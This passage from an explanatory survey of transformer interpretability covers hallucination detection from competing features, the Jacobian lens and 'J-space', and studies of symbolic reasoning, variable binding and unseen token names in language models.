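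*Ghost Tracks* (2026) reports preliminary evidence that a model might produce a false answer when it has several candidates and none becomes dominant. The study linked sparse autoencoder features across layers and tracked several candidates at a time. Correct answers tended to have one dominant feature. In hallucinations, which are fluent but false answers, several features became active for a while and none clearly dominated.

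The strongest signals were the gap between the leading feature and its rivals, and the entropy of the features. With three features, for example, shares of 90%, 5% and 5% have an entropy of 0.57 bits, while equal shares have an entropy of 1.58 bits. The study used such measures to detect hallucinations in a question-answering benchmark:

| Model | Detection score (AUROC) |
|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 0.903 |
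| GPT-2 Medium | 0.722 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.650 |

The score is the probability that the detector ranks a random hallucination as more suspicious than a random correct answer, so guessing would score 0.5. The detector is good on Phi-2 but weak on Qwen, and all three models are small. *Ghost Tracks* describes its evidence as correlational. A hard question might produce both rival features and a false answer without one causing the other. The method also depends on matching features between layers, which can be unreliable.

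Hallucinations can have other causes. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude 3.5 Haiku named a famous one that he did not write. Lindsey and colleagues found that features for being unable to answer are active by default when Claude responds to a user, and that features for familiar names suppress them. Karpathy's name had activated some of these familiarity features. When the researchers suppressed those strongly enough, Claude declined to answer. This is causal evidence that a familiar name can lead Claude to answer even when it lacks the requested information.

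### Concepts held for flexible use

Gurnee and colleagues looked for concepts that a model could put into words, even if it was not about to do so. Their tool, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, measures how a small change to a vector in one layer affects the model's output at the same position and later ones:

J_l = average of ∂h_L(t′) / ∂h_l(t)

Here h_l(t) is the vector at position t after layer l, and h_L(t′) is the vector after the final layer at position t′, where t′ ≥ t. The average covers 1,000 text samples. Multiplying J_l by W_U gives one direction per token in the vocabulary. The direction for "spider" is roughly the one in which a small change raises the score of "spider" most, averaged over many contexts. Averaging filters out effects specific to a single text.

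In the middle layers, about 25 of these directions are typically active at once. The researchers use the term "J-space" for the set of vectors that such small groups can form. It accounts for at most a tenth of the variation in the model's vectors.

The main test of the J-space swaps one concept for another. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers. When the researchers exchanged the strengths of the "spider" and "ant" directions and left the rest of the vector unchanged, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 6 instead of 8. In a couplet, replacing the planned rhyme "fight" with "light" changed "coming fight" to "morning light". This is further evidence of planning, obtained without a transcoder.

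Across 50 questions with an unstated intermediate step, swaps produced the intended answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the animals took effect earlier than swapping the answers directly, by about 17% of the network's depth. If the direction for "ant" already contained some of "6", both swaps should have worked at the same depth.

Gurnee and colleagues also found directions for the intermediate concepts without using the lens and split each into a part inside the J-space and a remainder. Swapping the J-space part changed the answer to the intended one in 61% of cases, although it made up only about 10–15% of the direction's variance. Swapping the remainder did so in 28% of cases, and in 6% when they stopped it from affecting the J-space.

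A model can use the same concept in the J-space to answer different questions. Replacing "France" with "China" changed the capital, language and continent that the model gave. Swaps were less reliable in a larger test that also included months, animals and numbers, where they succeeded in 76 of 192 trials. Doubling the strength of the swap raised this to 101.

Other uses of the same information do not depend on the J-space. When the model read a Spanish passage, swapping "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space changed the famous author it named from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when asked to continue the passage, the model still wrote in Spanish.

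Removing the ten strongest J-lens directions at each position, across many layers, reduced accuracy on questions with an unstated step to near zero but hardly affected sentiment classification. In ordinary text, the removal disrupted predictions that depended on details the context only suggested, such as the nationality of a botanist who had named a species, and the model gave a more generic continuation instead. These inferred details are therefore good candidates for contextual hypotheses.

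### What the J-space reveals about FFNs

The J-lens follows the effects of a change through both attention and FFNs, so it cannot show which of them produced a concept. Gurnee and colleagues examined FFNs separately by feeding J-lens directions into the next layer's FFN and measuring the length of its output. In the middle layers, the output was up to about ten times as long as for random directions. The output directions of individual neurons from the previous layer produced no such increase.

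FFNs therefore respond unusually strongly to J-space concepts, but the length of the output vector does not show whether it repeats the concept, adds an associated fact or does something else. Feeding an FFN a single direction also differs from normal use, where many features are present. Attention matters too, since turning off the 1% of middle-layer heads that best relay J-space concepts cut the rate at which the model could report an artificially added concept from 54% to 9%. The researchers say they have not identified how concepts enter the J-space, so their results do not show that FFNs create them.

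Anthropic published responses from outside experts in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues). Much of the discussion concerns global workspace theory, the idea that information becomes conscious when a shared workspace makes it available to many processes in the brain. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, consider the J-space a landmark finding, but they objected that the first draft had not shown that entry into the workspace is all-or-nothing, and that 25 concepts seemed too many.

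Gurnee and colleagues then added experiments on both points. They blended the input vectors for two countries in sentences about travel and other topics. In early layers, the vector reflected each country roughly in proportion to its share of the blend, but from a little over a third of the way through the network, it usually stayed close to one country or the other. They also found that the J-space could hold only about six unrelated words from a list at once. These results suggest that the model tends to settle on one interpretation and can keep only a few separate ideas available, which makes the J-space more relevant to hypotheses.

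Other experts in the commentary think the case for a global workspace is inconclusive. Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability research at Google DeepMind, accepts the narrower claim that models store intermediate results in some kind of "cognitive space". His team replicated the core findings on Qwen 3.6 27B. He considers the J-lens useful but limited. He notes that the older method of applying the final matrix directly also finds this space, though less well.

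*J-Space* (2026), an independent explainer, compared the two methods on Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers. For a sentence about the animal that spins webs, the J-lens ranked "spiders" first in layers 22 to 24, while the older method showed "spider" only after layer 26.

Another limitation of the J-lens for studying hypotheses is that it lists single tokens without showing how they relate to one another. "Spider", "legs" and "eight" are easy to connect, but a list containing "pregnancy", "pressure" and "liver" would not show which is the cause and which are the symptoms. A hypothesis that is a rule, such as 2x + y, would be even harder to recognise.

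### Which cases show generation

Whether a candidate was missing from the prompt and whether the model computed it are separate matters. The table gives the most plausible reading of each case:

| Candidate | Missing from the prompt? | Does changing it affect the answer? | Most plausible reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas, spider | Yes | Yes | Recall in context |
| "Habit" as a rhyme | Yes | Yes | Recall in context |
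| "Rabbit" as a rhyme | Yes | Yes | Recall, possibly with combination |
| Preeclampsia | Yes | Yes | Generation of a hypothesis, by recall or combination |
| Intermediate results in arithmetic | Yes | Yes | Generation by combination |
| Common words in early layers | Sometimes | Unknown | Not drawn from the context |
| Multiple-choice options | No | Yes | Selection |
| Rival features in hallucinations | Unknown | Unknown | Cannot tell |

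Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 the arithmetic problem (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. The J-lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 in successively later layers, and activation patching confirmed that the model used the values in that order. This is the clearest case of combination because neither 4 nor 17 alone determines 21. The model may have looked up parts of the sum, as Claude does with last digits, but it had to combine the numbers to know what to look up. But a number calculated from the prompt is an intermediate fact, not an uncertain explanation.

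Preeclampsia is closer to what people usually mean by a hypothesis, since it could be wrong and the model had an alternative. But it is a textbook diagnosis that probably appeared many times in Claude's training data. A prompt could instead describe two invented diseases that have the same symptoms and differ only in which ones occur together. If Claude represented the right disease before naming it, adding up associations with individual symptoms could not explain the result.

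## What this implies for claims that transformers reason symbolically

Symbolic reasoning means applying rules to variables regardless of which values fill them, as ordinary computer programs do. Suppose a model correctly diagnoses one of two invented diseases. If it reasons symbolically, swapping the diseases' names throughout the prompt should swap its diagnosis and leave the rest of its reasoning unchanged. Critics have argued since the 1980s that neural networks are badly suited to this kind of reasoning, and some add that a network that succeeded would only be imitating a conventional computer.

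### What symbolic reasoning requires

Smolensky, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks*, illustrate the requirements with a rule that turns "the program was translated by a compiler" into "translated (a compiler, the program)":

x was V by y → V (y, x)

Here x, V and y are variables. To apply the rule, a system must bind each variable to a value, such as x to "the program" and y to "a compiler". It must then retrieve the values in the new order and move each one as a unit, even if it contains several words. The rule must work equally well for "my big dog was chased by a small black cat". The full list of 13 properties includes placing phrases inside other phrases and choosing the next step according to a phrase's structure.

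Misleading words in a prompt can show whether a model follows the prompt's pattern or relies on the words' usual meanings. If a prompt maps "thrice x" to "x x" and then gives "thrice a", the pattern requires "a a", even though "thrice" means three times. A correct answer doesn't show how the model found it, so researchers have looked for variables and binding inside trained models.

### Three kinds of attention head

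The most direct evidence comes from Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They gave Llama 3.1 70B two examples made of random tokens and an unfinished third:

iac ilege iac
ptest yi ptest
ks ixe ?

The answer is "ks" because the third item repeats the first, which is the ABA rule. Other prompts followed the ABB rule, in which the third item repeats the second. Llama got 95% right. The tokens were random, so associations between them could not have helped.

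The researchers propose that three kinds of attention head solve the task:

| Type of head | Layers | What it does in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Symbol abstraction | Early | Matches the second "iac" with the first and labels it A |
| Symbolic induction | Middle | Looks back at the third item of each example and predicts another A |
| Retrieval | Late | Finds the A in the unfinished line and copies its token, "ks" |

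The first step works because a head compares tokens to find a match but copies mostly the matching token's position in the line. As a result, "iac" and "ptest" can receive the same label.

To test this, Yang and colleagues wrote a second prompt that arranged the same tokens by the ABB rule: "ilege iac iac", "yi ptest ptest", "ixe ks". The answer is "ks" again, but "ks" is now a B. A head that carries only the token should therefore produce the same output in both prompts, while a head that carries the variable should not. The researchers copied individual heads' outputs from the second prompt into the first. If a head carries the variable, this should push the answer from "ks" towards "ixe". They measured the push as

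(s′(ixe) − s′(ks)) − (s(ixe) − s(ks))

where s is the model's score for a token before the change and s′ its score afterwards. If "ks" led by 4 points before and by 1 point afterwards, the result is 3, even though the answer stays the same. To find retrieval heads, the researchers kept the rule fixed and swapped the last two tokens.

The three kinds of head appeared in the predicted order. When the researchers removed the highest-scoring heads of any one kind, the probability of the right answer soon fell to almost zero. Removing low-scoring heads from the same layers had this effect only when nearly all heads were gone.

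A linear probe could also tell A from B in the heads' outputs, with about 98% accuracy on tokens it had not seen in training, much like the cross-vocabulary probes described earlier. But the outputs also contained traces of the tokens themselves, so the variables were not completely separate from their values. Yang and colleagues leave open whether the models carry out symbolic rules exactly or only approximate them.

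They repeated the main test on 12 other models. All the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models were nearly perfect with ten examples and had all three kinds of head. The four GPT-2 models did poorly and had few or no symbol abstraction heads, which fits the theory. But some GPT-2 heads passed the test for symbolic induction, a step that is supposed to use variables supplied by the abstraction heads. The test for abstraction heads may have missed some weak ones, or a head may be able to pass the induction test without working on variables.

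The same three stages appeared in Llama 3.1 70B for analogies between strings of letters and between words, but they often involved different heads. For word analogies, the symbolic induction heads that scored high on synonyms tended to score low on antonyms (a correlation of −0.63). Retrieval heads' scores on word analogies were almost uncorrelated with their scores on the other two tasks. A general-purpose symbol processor would presumably use the same heads for every relation, so Llama seems to have several similar mechanisms instead of one.

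### What this leaves for feed-forward networks

This account includes only attention heads, but all the FFNs were still running when the researchers removed heads, so FFNs could be preparing the vectors that the heads compare. The first patching experiments could not settle this because they replaced attention and FFN outputs together.

Copying "ks" makes few demands on an FFN, since the answer is already in the prompt. One of the letter puzzles demands more:

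i j k → i j l
b c d → b c e
w x y → ?

The answer is "w x z", and "z" appears nowhere in the prompt. Yang and colleagues measured the FFNs separately on these puzzles and found that the FFNs' effects came mostly after the retrieval heads. They suggest that the heads fetch "y" and the FFNs then change it to "z". This agrees with the earlier finding that upper FFNs matter most when a model cannot copy its answer.

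The change from "y" to "z" depends on the current letter's value and on alphabetical order, which the model must have learned in training. So the process treats letters as interchangeable until the last step, which requires stored knowledge about a particular letter. The FFNs' output must also depend on the rule, since the opposite rule would turn "y" into "x". The experiment does not show whether the FFNs detect "next letter" and "y" together or add a fixed shift, like the vector that turned countries into capitals.

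### Symbol processing without feed-forward networks

Smolensky and colleagues asked what attention could do alone. They designed a programming language for symbolic rules and a compiler that turns its programs into the weights of a transformer without FFNs. Their main example swaps the strings on either side of a marker, V:

B C V D E → D E V B C
F G V J K L → J K L V F G

The network is given the first line and the left half of the second, and has to produce the right half. One program labels each symbol with its role, such as "first string" or "marker", and another writes the answer. After J, the second program writes K because K followed J in the prompt, which an ordinary induction head can do. After L, it has to start a new part, so it looks up what came after the second string in the example's answer, finds a marker, and writes V.

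Each symbol's vector has separate blocks for its identity, position, role and other properties. A head attends to a position only if every property specified in the head's query matches. A head whose query specifies the first symbol of the second string therefore detects a conjunction, just as a neuron can detect "Golden Gate" and "Bridge" together.

The model has no FFNs because its task only involves copying symbols, never turning one into another. The paper also proves that networks of this type can compute anything a computer can if a block of layers can repeat as often as necessary. An FFN is therefore not essential for computing new features, at least in this design.

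Unlike an ordinary transformer, this design uses attention that requires exact matches and can look ahead to later positions, which the general proof depends on. It has no FFNs, but it also applies a non-linear step at every position, which does some of what an FFN might otherwise do. For example, suppose a block records the role "first string" as (1, 0), and a head then writes "second string" at double strength, giving (1, 2). The non-linear step sets the largest entry to 1 and the other to 0, which gives (0, 1) and erases the old role.

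The compiled network correctly answered every question in four sets of 1,000 questions. Three of the sets used unfamiliar symbols, longer strings or more strings, and trained models struggled with these. Smolensky and colleagues stress that their work shows what a transformer can compute, not what it can learn. They offer the steps of their program as hypotheses for researchers to test in trained models.

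### Learning to bind variables

Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, studied whether a transformer can learn binding from examples. They trained one with 12 layers on short programs like this:

k = 2
j = k
w = j
What is w?

The real programs had 16 assignments. The relevant chain was one to four steps long, and the other chains were distractions, some of which branched off from it. The finished model was correct on more than 99.9% of programs it had not seen.

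The transformer learned in three stages. At first it guessed numbers and was right about 12% of the time. It then learned to give the number from the first or second line, which raised its accuracy to 56% because long chains often started there. Much later it learned to follow the chain.

To trace how the model did this, the researchers changed the number at the start of the chain and copied vectors from the changed run into the original run. The number moved from one assignment to the next mainly through attention heads in layers 6 to 9. One head handled both the second and third steps, so the model seems to reuse an operation instead of learning each step separately.

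The model also kept numbers and variable names in different parts of the residual stream. Exchanging only the number part had the intended effect in 92% of cases, and exchanging only the name part did so in 87%. Wu and colleagues compare this with a computer's memory, which stores values at addresses.

When the answer was on the first line, the model usually still used its early shortcut, copying the number straight to the end of the program without following the chain. A model can therefore have a general rule and still produce many of its correct answers by a simpler method.

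The experiments did not test FFNs separately. Wu and colleagues mention an earlier study of LLaMA 13B by Davies and colleagues, which traced the retrieval of variables' values to nine attention heads and one FFN. That suggests FFNs play a small role in binding, but it does not show what the FFN contributes.

### Names that training never used

A model that ignored values completely should have no difficulty with a new variable name. Lazić, Fowl and colleagues (2026), in *To See the Unseen*, tested this with logic problems such as "If A then B. A is true. Is B true?" They trained small transformers to write out the reasoning before answering, and kept 100 tokens out of the training data.

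Ordinary transformers did well with familiar names but failed if even one name was new. They had learned never to write the unused tokens, so they left the new name out of their reasoning or replaced it with a familiar one.

When several names were new, there was a second problem. During training, the vectors that the model uses to score unused tokens had become nearly identical. The equation for ordinary gradient descent helps explain why. If W_i is the vector for an unused token i, each training step changes it to

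W_i − η(λW_i + average of p_i φ)

Here φ is the model's final vector for a training example, p_i is the probability it gives token i on that example, η is the step size, and λ is the strength of weight decay, which pulls all weights towards zero. Only tokens that appear in the answers have an extra term that pulls their vectors towards the examples where they are correct. Training pushes the vectors of unused tokens in roughly the same direction as one another.

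For example, suppose two vectors start as (1, 0) and (0, 1), and training adds (−5, −5) to both. They become (−4, −5) and (−5, −4), and their cosine similarity rises from 0 to 0.98. Weight decay then shrinks the remaining difference. Lazić and colleagues prove that this happens once the model gives the unused tokens a low enough probability. Their models use the same vectors for input tokens, so "if U1 then U2" also looks almost the same as "if U2 then U1".

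Their remedy was to add heads that copy the original embeddings of tokens in the prompt straight to the end of the network, train the models on up to 9,600 different names, and keep the embeddings from collapsing by either freezing them at their random starting values or resetting them every 100 steps. The copying heads and varied names were enough when only one name was new, but not when all the names were new. With frozen embeddings, even models without copying heads could handle new names, though models with them did better.

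The copying heads are relevant here because they bypass the FFNs. Lazić and colleagues suggest that an arbitrary embedding may be hard to preserve through many layers with FFNs. If so, the processing that helps FFNs compute new features could hinder a task that only requires passing on a symbol unchanged.

Collapse does not always make a model fail. When the researchers reset the embeddings only early in training, the vectors became similar again, with a cosine of about 0.9, but most models with copying heads could still tell the names apart. Freezing embeddings also has a drawback, since general language models usually benefit from training them.

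Google's Gemma 3 models, which have 99 tokens reserved for later use, show signs of the same problem. In the smallest model, the average cosine similarity between these tokens is 0.78, compared with 0.09 for ordinary tokens. In the largest, the figures are 0.24 and 0.01. Fine-tuning the smallest model to 90% accuracy on logic problems took about 5,000 steps when the variables were reserved tokens, and about 500 when they were adjectives or letters. This probably matters little in everyday use, because a model splits an invented name into familiar pieces. But it shows that a model can follow a rule perfectly for thousands of names without being able to apply it to every name.

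### Applying a rule and proposing one

In the last two experiments, the prompt states the rules. A model that reliably follows "if A then B" may still be unable to suggest that rule after seeing A and B occur together, because following a stated rule is deduction and suggesting one is closer to abduction. Evidence that transformers can bind variables is therefore only weak evidence that they form hypotheses.

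This argument does not explain away the ABA experiment, because the prompt does not include the rule that the third item repeats the first. The model infers this rule from two examples, and changing its representation of the pattern shifts the answer in the expected direction. The pattern therefore qualifies as a contextual hypothesis, and the experiment shows more than rule application.

It is harder to say exactly which rule the model inferred, because "repeat the first item", "repeat the item before last" and "make the line read the same in both directions" all give "ks". Four-item lines could tell these rules apart. After A B C, the first rule gives A, the second gives B, and no fourth item can satisfy the third rule.

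Yang and colleagues used longer patterns, such as ABCB, to study what symbolic induction heads attend to. The heads seemed to find the matching place in earlier examples mainly by its position in the line. The model may therefore predict whichever role filled that position in the earlier examples, without representing a general statement of the rule.

The causal tests for this task also compared only two patterns, ABA and ABB, which are the only possibilities if the third item must repeat one of the first two. Ordinary text contains plenty of repetition, so training may have made both familiar. If so, the model would be recognising a known pattern, like the Markov chain model that identified which stored process had produced a sequence. Smolensky and colleagues quote a conclusion by Wies and colleagues that learning from examples in a prompt is "more about identifying the task than about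 learning it". Gray's experiment with withheld pairs of operations was more demanding in this respect, because the right pair had never occurred in training.

One could object that, within a known class of templates, proposing a rule can be a matter of applying a more general one. The labelling program in the attention-only network, for instance, infers a template from one example by following fixed rules. It treats a string that appears on both sides of the example but changes in the next question as the value of a variable, and a symbol that stays the same as a marker.

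But the class limits what the program can propose. It cannot handle a template that uses the same symbol in two places. To multiply two fractions, the researchers had to write the second pair of brackets as "((" and "))" to make them count as different symbols. The program cannot widen its own class to allow repeated brackets, as a person who noticed the problem could. The Bayesian models had a similar limit, since a hypothesis that starts with zero probability stays at zero. The evidence from attention heads shows that trained models can infer simple rules from examples, but not that they can come up with a new kind of rule.

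### Are transformers limited to lists?

Klein (2025), in *What do Language Models Model?*, gives a philosophical reason to doubt that transformers process language as people do. His argument concerns the format of a representation, meaning how it organises information, rather than its content. He calls ordered lists linear and structures such as trees and graphs supralinear. This sense of "linear" is unrelated to linear directions in activation space. Since Noam Chomsky's work in the 1950s, many linguists have argued that grammar requires more than a list, because words form phrases, which form larger phrases.

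Klein starts from the fact that a transformer's basic operations do not depend on the order of its vectors. If tokens can attend in both directions and the input has no position information, shuffling the tokens only shuffles the outputs in the same way. The mask that keeps most chatbots from attending to later positions introduces an order, but it also prevents later words from changing the vectors of earlier ones.

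Klein illustrates the problem with "To fish, you need a rod" and "To fish, you are a giant". "Fish" is a verb in the first sentence and a noun in the second, but the reader can tell which only from the words that follow. The model's vectors at "fish" are the same in both sentences. The model cannot go back and attach "fish" to a different part of a tree, so Klein concludes that its format is at most a list. He suggests that transformers imitate simple machines that move from state to state as they read, and that they model the text they were trained on, not the human abilities that produced it.

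Klein concedes that this argument is not conclusive, because a later position could hold a description of the whole tree so far. He sees no obvious way for a transformer to do this, since each position and each operation would have to handle structures of any complexity.

This concession weakens the argument considerably. A model makes its next prediction at the last position, where attention can bring together information from "fish" and "need a rod". An FFN there could combine the two to represent fishing as an activity, without changing the earlier vector. Experiments would then be needed to determine how large a structure one position can hold.

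The attention-only network also shows how a list of vectors can encode a tree. Each symbol carries labels for the larger parts it belongs to, so symbols in the same part share a label. But this network can look ahead. In the string-swapping task, it can identify the first V as a marker only because V appears again in the next question. It therefore does not show how a model with a mask, which cannot look ahead, could revise an early label.

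The variable-binding model is more relevant because it does have a mask. The assignments in its programs form a branching graph, and the model follows the right branch. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes another trained transformer, whose "deduction heads" carry information up a tree, one level per layer. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) argues that researchers can interpret some learned representations directly as a form of symbol processing.

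Klein could answer that a model can represent facts about a tree without having a tree-like format, which would require operations that reliably preserve the tree's structure. The binding model partly meets this standard, since it stores values, follows references and retrieves the result. However, each variable in its programs refers only to earlier lines, so the model never has to revise anything. A model that moves up one level of the tree per layer will also run out of layers if the tree is too deep.

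Writing out intermediate steps can help with both problems. Lazić and colleagues trained logic models that repeated the full list of known facts before each new deduction, so later positions could work from an updated copy. Similarly, if a model repeated the sentence about fishing, the second "fish" would come after "need a rod", so the model could represent it as a verb from the start.
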